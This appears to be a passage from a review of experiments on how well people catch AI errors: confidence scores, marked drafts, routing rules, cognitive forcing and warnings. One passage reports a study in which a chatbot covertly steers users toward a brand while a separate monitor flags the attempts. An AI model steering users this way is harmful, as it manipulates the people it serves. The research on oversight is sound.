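*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI model. When participants could see the model's confidence, they relied on the model more in high-confidence cases than in low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggested that participants may not have had enough knowledge beyond what the model already captured. A confidence score can show a reviewer that a recommendation is doubtful, but the reviewer still has to work out the right answer.

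Reviewers don't always heed a low score either. In the DeepMind study, the people who overrelied on the AI's judgement when they also saw its confidence were rating sentences for which that confidence was 62% or lower, and the display labelled even 65% as "low".

Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier research that numeric confidence does not reliably improve people's reliance on AI, and that verbal expressions of uncertainty may work better. They cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers contained first-person hedges like the one in the title, participants agreed with it less and were more accurate. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

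The experiment compared one wording with another, so it doesn't show that words work better than numbers. Hedges, like scores, help people find errors only if they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a language model hedges equally often on both, its readers will become more sceptical of all its answers but no better at finding the wrong ones.

A screen could also explain why the system is unsure, for example because two pieces of evidence conflict. That would give the reviewer something specific to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tested explanations of uncertainty in a fact-checking experiment, varying the AI's correctness and certainty independently. Tests of confidence displays need this kind of design. If the AI in the test is certain only when it is right, a display that teaches people to follow certainty will seem to work, but in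 real use those people would miss the AI's confident mistakes.

### Marks on the parts that need checking

A single confidence score is a poor guide to a long output, which may contain three false statements among 40 true ones. A designer can mark the doubtful passages instead. These marks differ from the highlights in the previous section, which showed what had influenced the algorithm's decision and did little to help people find mistakes.

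Accenture, a consulting firm, and researchers from MIT tested such marks in a field experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. The participants were 140 of the firm's research professionals, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), a sponsored commentary by an Accenture executive. Each had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles, and could consult any source and use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

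The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the drafts. The first had no marks. The second marked possible errors in orange and had a blue list below the draft of anything the prompt asked for that the draft left out. The third added purple marks on text that was probably correct because it matched the prompt and other information sources.

| Version of the draft | Omissions detected | Extra time, first task | Extra time, second task |
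|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 17% | – | – |
| Errors and omissions marked | 54% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Errors, omissions and probably correct text marked | 48% | 43% | 61% |

People with unmarked drafts also missed 31% more errors than people with marked ones in the first task and 10% more in the second. The purple marks don't seem to have been worthwhile, since people who had them spent much more time and showed no sign of better detection, though groups of fewer than 50 people are too small to establish whether 54% is really higher than 48%.

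The large improvement on omissions makes sense, because a reader can't see a missing fact on the page and a list of them saves the work of comparing the draft with the prompt. But the tool was hypothetical. The researchers produced its marks partly by algorithm and partly by hand, so the marks were probably more accurate than those of a tool an organisation could buy. The article also doesn't report how often participants removed correct text, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from participants getting better at telling errors from correct text.

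The researchers also left some errors unmarked to measure how well people detected them. The article gives no separate result for these errors, though that result is needed to judge whether marks are safe. For example, people might find 40% of the errors in a draft without marks. With marks, they might find 80% of the marked errors but only 25% of the others, because they skim the unmarked passages. If the tool marked 70% of all errors, people would find 63.5% of the total. If it marked fewer than about 27%, they would find fewer errors than they would without marks.

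These numbers are invented, but readers do sometimes neglect what a machine leaves unmarked. The breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service found far fewer of the cancers the AI had failed to mark than they did when working without it. An organisation that adds marks should therefore plant unmarked errors in its tests and report the results for them separately.

Participants in all three groups agreed about equally that they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline, who led the MIT side of the work, interprets this as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler interpretation is that the marks pointed out errors without teaching anyone how to find them. In that case, people who had got used to the marks would do no better than anyone else when the tool missed an error.

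### Following confident predictions too little

With a routing rule, reviewers do not have to decide which cases need their attention. To set one, an organisation needs to know the confidence level at which its reviewers stop improving on the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues measured this with 1,501 American adults, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate estimates raised their chance of winning a $20 prize.

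Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, well above chance. But when it put the probability above 69% or below 33%, they did worse than if they had followed it. They also put less effort into those statements, taking about 40% less time when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when it put the probability at 50%.

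This under-response to AI is compatible with the experiments in which people followed wrong advice. Suppose an algorithm is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer misses five of the ten errors and rejects nine of the 90 correct recommendations. Half the errors get through, yet the reviewer has still rejected too many recommendations, because accuracy has fallen from 90% to 86%.

The formula for appropriate reliance gives the general rule. Let q be the algorithm's accuracy at a given level of confidence, H the reviewer's detection rate and F the false rejection rate. When there are two possible answers, review improves accuracy only if the errors it catches outnumber the correct recommendations it throws out:

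(1 − q)H > qF, or H/F > q/(1 − q)

If a missed error is k times as bad as a false rejection, the left side of the first inequality is multiplied by k. The next table applies this rule to a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. It shows the highest false rejection rate at which review is still worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time:

| Algorithm's accuracy at this confidence | Both mistakes equally bad | Missed error ten times as bad |
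|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Any rate |
| 80% | 15% | Any rate |
| 95% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 6.1% |

Agarwal and colleagues aimed for the highest accuracy, which means weighting both kinds of mistake equally. With equal weights, an ordinary reviewer has almost no chance of improving on an algorithm that is 95% confident. The last column is more realistic for cancer screening, where the argument for automating confident cases is much weaker.

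Participants responded too little to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. In a further analysis, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight participants gave to the AI's probability and to their own judgement. The ideal weight for each is 1 if the two are independent, but participants gave the AI about 0.8 and themselves about 1.6. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1.

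Professional radiologists in an earlier experiment made the opposite error, giving their own judgement a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. Two experiments on different tasks can't show whether this explanation is right, but an organisation shouldn't assume that its experts will respond to a score as online participants did.

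### When to automate, assist or withhold

There are too many ways to combine automation with partial or full disclosure of a score to test them all. Agarwal and colleagues' method needs only one curve, which shows how often people are right at each probability they might see. An experiment in which everyone sees the exact probability is enough to estimate the curve.

The designer then compares the curve with the accuracy of the AI alone. The AI should decide where the curve is lower, and a person should decide elsewhere. The shape of the curve determines what that person should see. On this task, the curve dipped in the middle. People were right about 73% of the time when they saw a probability of 24% and about 79% of the time when they saw 81%, for an average of 76%. If the screen had shown the average probability, 52.5%, for both kinds of statement, the curve predicts that people would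 have been right only about 63% of the time. Showing exact probabilities is therefore better than showing their average whenever the curve has this shape.

Withholding information could help if a confident score made people stop working, because their accuracy could then be lower with a precise score than with a vague one. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which this seems to have happened. More precise AI predictions reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI.

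The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. They must do equally well on a statement marked 70% whether the AI is always 70% sure of such statements or the figure averages some at 50% and others at 90%. To check whether predictions based on this assumption hold up, the researchers tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants. The accuracy figures cover all statements, including those the AI decided alone, and the last column gives the average human time per statement on the same basis:

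| Decided by the AI alone | What people saw on the rest | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 33% or above 69% | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Probability below 39% or above 68% | Only the average for these statements | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Nothing | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Nothing | One of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
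| Nothing | Only the average for all statements | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Automating the cases where the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and more than halved the human work. On the remaining cases, showing the AI's exact probability made no detectable difference (p = 0.44). A probability near 50% contains little information, so the organisation could leave it off the screen. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people, since having them work together on the same case added very little.

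For organisations that want or need a person to make every decision, the score is worth showing, since it raised accuracy by 3.5 points compared with no score. People who saw one of three values (24%, 57% or 81%) did as well as people who saw the exact figure, so the score doesn't need to be precise. A display of low, medium and high might therefore be enough, though participants saw percentages, and words or colours could have a different effect.

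The predictions were furthest off for people who had no score, who did 1.6 points better than expected. This is probably because statements on which the AI is confident also tend to be easier for people, which the assumption doesn't account for. This error didn't change the ranking of the main policies. A more serious limitation for this subject is that the researchers report accuracy but not the detection rate. Their best policy could raise accuracy while letting more of the AI's confident errors through, because nobody reviews those cases.

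Agarwal and colleagues also used the curve to predict results with a stronger AI, without recruiting new participants. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model with access to the web, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Its advantage over letting the AI decide everything would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

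However, those figures depend on the answer key. The researchers inspected 20 of the newer model's supposed errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous official answers. At this level of accuracy, faults in the key can easily be larger than the benefit of human review being measured.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

The DeepMind study shows what routing does to the errors themselves. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide every sentence on which its confidence was above 62% and sent the rest to people. These counts follow from the published percentages:

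| Who decides | Sentences | AI errors | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,638 | about 125 | 92.4% |
| People | 280 | about 111 | 60.5% |
| Total | 1,918 | about 236 | 87.7% |

The confidence score separated right from wrong fairly well. The 280 sentences with the lowest scores contained more than three times as many errors as the 34 or so expected in a random selection of 280. People therefore saw 47% of the errors while reviewing only 15% of the sentences. About 40% of the cases they reviewed were errors, compared with 12% in the full set.

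The reviewers never saw the other 125 errors. Even if they had decided all 280 sentences correctly, accuracy could not have exceeded 1,793 out of 1,918, or about 93.5%. Improving the reviewers' screen, training or incentives could not have raised that limit.

The combined accuracy was 89.3% with unaided reviewers and 91.3% with reviewers who saw search results and quoted evidence. At the higher accuracy, about 167 errors remained. Reviewers were responsible for about 42 of them, and the other 125, or three-quarters, were in cases that the routing rule did not send to a reviewer.

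The 91.3% is also harder to achieve than it looks, because it comes from a majority vote among several people on each sentence. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% of the time as a majority. With one such person per sentence, the combined accuracy would have been about 89.8%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, more experienced reviewers without AI assistance reached 90.3% under the same routing rule. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences. They acknowledge that they did not test it on separate data, where it might do slightly worse.

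Sending more sentences to people would let them catch more of the AI's errors, but it would also give them more correct judgements to reject. On the 280 sentences, unaided people's detection rate was 2.1 times their false rejection rate. This ratio was higher than the AI's odds of being right, about 1.5 to 1, so review improved accuracy. On the other 1,638 sentences, the odds were about 12 to 1. People would probably do better on those, since confident cases tend to be easier, but their ratio would have to be above about 12 for review to improve accuracy. In the study, the advantage over the AI alone disappeared once the threshold rose to about 74%.

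An organisation that considers missed errors much worse than false rejections should set its threshold higher than Jain and colleagues did and accept some loss of overall accuracy. Otherwise, it needs a score that better separates errors from correct cases, because only that would bring more of the 125 errors to reviewers without also sending them many more correct cases. In either case, it has to check a random sample of what the algorithm decides alone, because it would not otherwise know about the errors there. In this study, a sample of 100 such sentences would have contained seven or eight errors on average.

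## Judging before seeing the recommendation, and other steps that slow the reviewer

Designers can decide when the reviewer sees the recommendation and what the reviewer must do before accepting it. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think before they accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs (deliberate pauses before settling on a diagnosis).

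Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argue that people rarely examine each recommendation. Instead, they form a general view of how good the system is and follow it or ignore it accordingly. An explanation does little for someone who isn't reading it critically, so the designer has to interrupt the habit. Designers have tried several kinds of interruption:

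- **Answering first.** Reviewers record their own answer before they see the recommendation. They can't start from the machine's answer, and a disagreement may make them curious about the reason for it.
- **A forced wait.** The recommendation appears after a delay, during which reviewers are supposed to form a view that they can test it against.
- **Advice on request.** Reviewers see the recommendation only if they ask for it. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and they may think harder about advice they did.
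- **A partial explanation.** The system withholds some of its reasoning, and reviewers have to work out the rest.
- **A question about the output.** Reviewers might have to name an assumption behind an AI system's plan, or predict what would happen if one of its steps failed.

If these steps work as intended, reviewers will reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, and d′ will rise. But the steps could also lead reviewers to go against more recommendations of both kinds, which would lower c without raising d′. This could happen because people who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it, and people who never ask for a recommendation can't be swayed by it.

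### More errors caught, but no gain in accuracy

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 American online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right on 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the photograph.

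There were three forcing versions. In one, participants had to click to see the suggestion. In another they answered first, and in the third they waited 30 seconds. Two further versions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. A final version had no AI. Each participant used two versions and judged 12 meals with each, not counting a practice question. These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

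| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003) and more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected. But people working alone chose correctly on 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. About a quarter of the time, people with either kind of screen rejected the wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong ingredient. When the researchers counted the whole swap, including the replacement, the share of wrong suggestions that people followed fell only from 30% to 26%, a statistically insignificant change.

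Overall accuracy was the same with and without forcing, so the additional wrong suggestions people caught must have been roughly offset by additional correct ones they rejected. The published averages imply that the false rejection rate rose from about 28% to 33%, while the detection rate rose from 36% to 52%. This means d′ rose from 0.22 on the screens that showed the suggestion immediately to 0.49 on the forcing versions, while c fell from 0.47 to 0.20. On a rough calculation, the fall in c is more than three times its standard error, but the rise in d′ is less than twice its standard error. The forcing steps clearly made people readier to reject suggestions. They may also have helped people tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, but the evidence for that is weaker.

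The experiment can't show which step produced the effect. The three forcing versions didn't differ significantly from one another, but only about 44 people used each version, and each person saw three wrong suggestions with it.

### When physicians abandon a correct first answer

Answering first protects reviewers only if they stick to correct answers when the machine disagrees. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would do so while an AI system got steadily worse. They had 19 resident physicians, 11 more experienced physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with the help of two visual displays of the sound.

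The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw its recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation. They could then replay the recording and change their answer.

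The researchers expected the second group to override the AI's mistakes more often, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the experiment (p = 0.716). Average accuracy fell from 81.5% on the first ten sounds to 58.3% on the last ten. On those ten, the group that answered first scored 52.1%, and the group that saw the recommendation first scored 64.6%. Every recommendation there was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these scores are also the rates at which each group detected the AI's errors.

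The gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037). But the 12.5 percentage point difference in the last block has a standard error of about seven points, so it is weak evidence that answering first did harm. It is stronger evidence against a large benefit, which would have been very unlikely to produce a result like this.

Physicians' first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the final answers. Physicians had often recorded the right diagnosis and then given it up. Even so, their confidence in their first answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

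That would have been a reasonable response to what they had been told. Suppose a physician is right on 80% of cases, believes the AI is right on 96%, and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, one of them must be right:

- The AI is right and the physician wrong on 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases.
- The physician is right and the AI wrong on 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2% of cases.

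Physicians should therefore expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements, whether or not they answered first. Answering first made them think about the heart sound, but they needed to reconsider the AI's accuracy.

They had some evidence for doing so. Under the same assumptions, the physician would disagree on about 22% of cases with an AI that was 96% accurate, and on 80% of cases with one that was always wrong. Yet only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, volunteered afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline. Software that stores first answers could count the disagreements and alert someone when they become more frequent, which would be useful even if reviewers kept deferring to the AI.

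Several features of the experiment limit its conclusions. Each group had only 24 people. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could be mistaken for an effect of the AI's falling reliability, although the steady accuracy of the first answers makes this less worrying. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken. The effect of this mismatch can't be separated from the effect of the AI being wrong every time. The mismatch may also have affected the two groups differently, because one encountered it before seeing the recommendation and the other afterwards.

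### Advice on request

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) concerns the order in which people and AI work in clinical imaging. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the idea that people weigh advice differently depending on when they receive it. Kokje and colleagues ran three preregistered online experiments in which people in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was wrong on three pairs in every block of 40, an accuracy of 92.5%.

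In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict immediately on half the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They asked for it on 27% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, having to ask lowered the odds of a correct decision by 13% (p = 0.049). When it was wrong, having to ask raised the odds by about 40%. The second effect wasn't significant on its own, but the difference between the two was (p = 0.014). This pattern fits a lower criterion, with people following their own judgement more often whether or not the AI was right.

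When people asked for the machine's verdict, they agreed with it more often than when it appeared by default, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. If so, making reviewers ask offers little protection on the cases they find hardest, because they tend to accept the answer they get.

People used requests differently in the second experiment. The 77 participants always saw the AI's verdict, and on half the pairs they could also ask for the AI's similarity score for the two faces. They asked on 12.0% of the pairs where the verdict was right and 19.9% of those where it was wrong. These figures imply that about 12% of the verdicts they asked about were wrong, compared with 7.5% of all verdicts, so a request was a weak sign of error. After asking, participants followed the AI less often, which lowered their accuracy when it was right and didn't significantly raise it when it was wrong.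 People who ask for more information may already distrust the verdict, and a similarity score gives them no way to check whether their distrust is justified.

### Advice only after a disagreement

In the third experiment, 86 people worked through one block of pairs without AI and another with the AI's verdict shown immediately. In the remaining block they decided first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and then decided again. They knew that a contradiction didn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

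Kokje and colleagues report that this conditional advice reduced both kinds of mistake. As a share of all decisions, rejections of correct advice fell from 5.58% to 4.01%, and acceptances of wrong advice fell from 2.12% to 0.9%. But the 0.9% excludes wrong verdicts that participants had matched on their own, because they never saw those verdicts and so didn't count as accepting them. These cases made up another 1.92% of decisions, as the researchers point out, which brings the total of uncaught errors to 2.82%.

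An organisation cares whether the error gets through, not whether the reviewer saw the machine make it. Counted this way, the detection rate fell. The next table sets these results beside those from the meal experiment, whose false rejection rates are approximate:

| Task | When people saw the AI's answer | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | Immediately | 36% | 28% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
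| Meals | After a forcing step | 52% | 33% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Faces | Immediately | 71.7% | 6.0% | 2.13 | 0.49 |
| Faces | Only after a disagreement | 62.4% | 4.3% | 2.03 | 0.70 |

For the faces, sensitivity (d′) hardly changed and the response criterion (c) rose. People agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, the opposite of what happened with the meals.

The fall in detection is partly built into the procedure. Participants' first answers contradicted 74.4% of the AI's wrong verdicts, and they kept their answer in 83.9% of those disagreements, which gives the final detection rate of 62.4% (74.4% × 83.9%). There are only two possible answers, and the reviewer sees the AI's advice only after disagreeing with it, so a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI gets no second decision. The second decision can therefore lower detection but not raise it.

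This gives designers a simple rule for such a step:

Detection rate = share of errors reviewers catch alone × share of those they refuse to give up

The rule also roughly describes any two-answer task in which people answer first, since few will change their answer when the machine agrees with it. Answering first can therefore preserve reviewers' own ability to find errors, but not improve it. It helps little when reviewers would miss most of the errors anyway, as in the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used.

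The second decision still improved overall accuracy. When the AI contradicted them, participants switched to its answer in 59% of cases where it was right and only 16% where it was wrong, so they were fairly good at judging who had made the mistake. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made either kind of error. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's own 92.5%. This was not significantly higher than accuracy when participants saw the verdict immediately, but both were higher than accuracy without AI.

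Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and suggest it for high-risk work such as passport control. Their first experiment fits that conclusion reasonably well. The third doesn't once the unseen errors are included, because conditional advice led to fewer false rejections and more missed errors. Conditional advice would therefore be the wrong choice at a border where missing an impostor is much worse than delaying a genuine traveller. All these detection rates are based on only three wrong verdicts per person in each block, and the participants weren't professional identity checkers.

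### Leaving gaps and asking questions

The other forcing steps change what reviewers have to work out for themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which showed only part of the AI's solution. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but that the complete solution reduced this reliance further.

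If a gap in the reasoning made people think harder and so catch more mistakes, the partial solution should have worked better. The result fits better with the account Vasconcelos and colleagues tested using mazes, which holds that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. A missing step makes the answer harder to check, and the error may be in the part the reader can't see.

A question can direct reviewers' attention without hiding anything. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with plans, the lists of steps that some AI systems write before drafting a document. In the study, 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and carried it through to the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked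 a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps.

Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption the AI might have made there. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

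The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and the group that considered a failed step accepted the most (p = 0.008). The assumptions group also wrongly criticised the fewest sound plans, though this difference was not significant. Doing better on both would suggest that the group was better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. However, neither group differed significantly from people asked no question in how many flawed plans they accepted, so it is unclear whether the assumptions question helped, the failed-step question hurt, or both.

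A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw figures. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that the no-question group had (p = 0.002), although its raw accuracy was the highest of the four groups. The adjustment reverses the order of all four groups, and it also gives the flawed tasks higher accuracy, when their raw accuracy was lower. The simplest explanation is that the model was set up to predict inaccurate feedback and its results were mislabelled as odds of accurate feedback. In that case, the assumptions question did beat having no question. Until someone confirms this, the experiment justifies testing the question further but not adopting it.

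Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether it helps to make people write a reply when they see a warning. In their experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a presentation. At set points, the chatbot tried to steer them, for example towards a particular brand. When a separate program monitoring the conversation detected an attempt, some participants saw a warning, and others saw the warning and also had to write a reply.

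People with no help followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Those who only saw warnings followed 53.7%, a significant reduction, and those who also had to reply followed 63.0%, not significantly different from either. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction, but there was no sign that replying made the warnings more effective. One possible reason is that writing a reply takes attention away from the message that deserves scrutiny, but the researchers did not test this.

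The form of the question may matter more than the effort of answering it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which an AI system phrased its assessment of an argument as a question. People judged the logic of arguments better with these questions than with ordinary explanations or no feedback. This result concerns discernment, so it is closer to a gain in d′ than most of the evidence for cognitive forcing.

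### More thought, or only more rejection

The third face-matching experiment gives both rates needed to judge whether a forcing step improves discrimination. With the step, people accepted recommendations more often, but their discrimination (d′) barely changed. An approximate calculation from the meal experiment shows that people rejected recommendations more often and may have discriminated better.

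The heart-sound experiment could also help to settle the question. Its last block had no correct recommendations, so it has no false rejection rate. But the first three blocks had both correct and wrong recommendations. The published averages combine the two, but Schlicker and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could calculate the rejection rate for each. In the last block, physicians who answered first didn't reject more of the wrong recommendations. This already counts against the simplest version of either reading, that answering first improves judgement or that it makes people stubborn.

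The chatbot experiment can't distinguish between the two readings. The researchers counted only responses to recommendations that were meant to steer people, so a group that had stopped trusting the chatbot altogether would have scored best.

Cognitive forcing does not always change behaviour in the intended direction. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing steps with 373 participants who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with the help of a biased AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that none of the steps reduced the influence of the AI's bias on people's decisions. The sample was the largest among these experiments, which makes the null result harder to dismiss. But bias is especially difficult to catch one case at a time. A recommendation that overstates one patient's risk may look plausible, and thinking longer about that patient won't reveal that the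 system treats similar patients differently.

Given these results, a designer has more reason to expect a forcing step to change how readily people reject recommendations than how well they judge them, and whether people reject more or less readily depends on the procedure. A forcing step is most promising where reviewers can recognise errors on their own but lose that ability when they see the machine's answer first. An organisation can test this by comparing its reviewers' unaided detection rate with their rate when the recommendation is on the screen from the start. If the two rates are similar, reviewers have lost little ability that answering first could restore.

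### What the steps cost

Every forcing step takes time. Participants in the meal experiment spent an average of 15 minutes on 26 questions and the surveys, or less than 35 seconds per question, so a 30-second wait is nearly as long as the average question took. If reviewers have more cases than they can check, a step that raises the detection rate from 36% to 52% helps them catch more errors per hour only if it lengthens each review by less than 44%.

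Answering first can take even more effort on a difficult case, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before getting any help, so the algorithm saves little or no labour. Showing advice only when the reviewer and the algorithm disagree keeps the rest of the process short. In the face-matching experiment, participants had to decide a second time on only about 15% of pairs. Schlicker and colleagues accept that answering first lengthens diagnosis, but suggest that it may also help physicians keep skills they would lose by leaving the first judgement to a machine.

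Reviewers may also dislike the extra work. Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed fewer wrong suggestions with the designs they trusted and liked less, but this trade-off rests mainly on correlations between people's ratings and their performance. Someone who trusts the AI will tend to follow its mistakes whatever the design, so these correlations would probably appear even if nobody disliked the forcing steps. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing versions as more complex than the immediate ones (2.95 against 2.64), but their ratings of trust, task difficulty and how much they wanted to use the system did not differ significantly.

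People's preferences are a poor guide to which step to choose. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people found the question about a failed step more helpful than the one about assumptions, yet those who answered it accepted more flawed plans than the other groups. Ratings of mental workload didn't differ significantly among the four groups, so a short question need not add much work, though repetition could change that. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people assign to language models in decisions, mentions findings that forcing steps can worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians, who stop paying attention to prompts they see too often. Experiments that last an hour or less can't measure these effects of repetition.

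The benefits may also vary with a person's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy and seek out mental effort. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats this trait as an important difference between users because earlier work found that people high in it gained more from cognitive forcing and from explanations shown without a recommendation. In the meal experiment, the share of completely correct swaps when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition (p = 0.002). Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

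The gap was much smaller for the first half of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of people who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among those high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the others. The second group gained little in finding the best replacement, but their doubts could still be useful to an organisation that sends rejected cases to a colleague.

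## Warnings, training, feedback and incentives

An organisation can try to change reviewers' attitudes or skills without adding a forcing step that interrupts them on every case. It can warn them that the algorithm makes mistakes, train them to look for those mistakes, show them how past cases turned out or reward them for being right. These measures usually cost less than rebuilding the review screen. Article 14 of the EU AI Act implies a need for warnings and training, since it calls for overseers to understand a system's limits.

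### A warning before the work begins

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which participants classified pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave a verdict on each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same narrow majority of one colour. In the researchers' earlier work, people doing this task alone were wrong at most 6% of the time.

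In the first experiment, one group of students read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, another read that 20% were wrong, and a third read nothing about its accuracy (175 students in total). In the second, half of 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 new participants and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI.

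There were only two possible answers, so the published error rates give both measures directly. The false rejection rates below cover only the samples with the opposite narrow majority, which the AI judged correctly. Every group made almost no mistakes on the easier samples.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 71% | 5% |
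| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 80% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 87% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | 70% | 6% |
| 2 | General warning | 83% | 6% |
| 3 | Nothing about errors | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | General warning | 68% | 5% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI | 96% | 13% |

For the group without AI, "rejecting" a recommendation means giving the opposite answer.

In the first two experiments, people caught more errors and rejected hardly any more correct recommendations, so they became better at telling the two apart. This kind of success seems unusual, and the task probably explains it. Anyone who looked carefully at a sample could see the right answer, so a warning that made people look was enough. If reviewers couldn't recognise the error by looking, a warning would only make them more suspicious.

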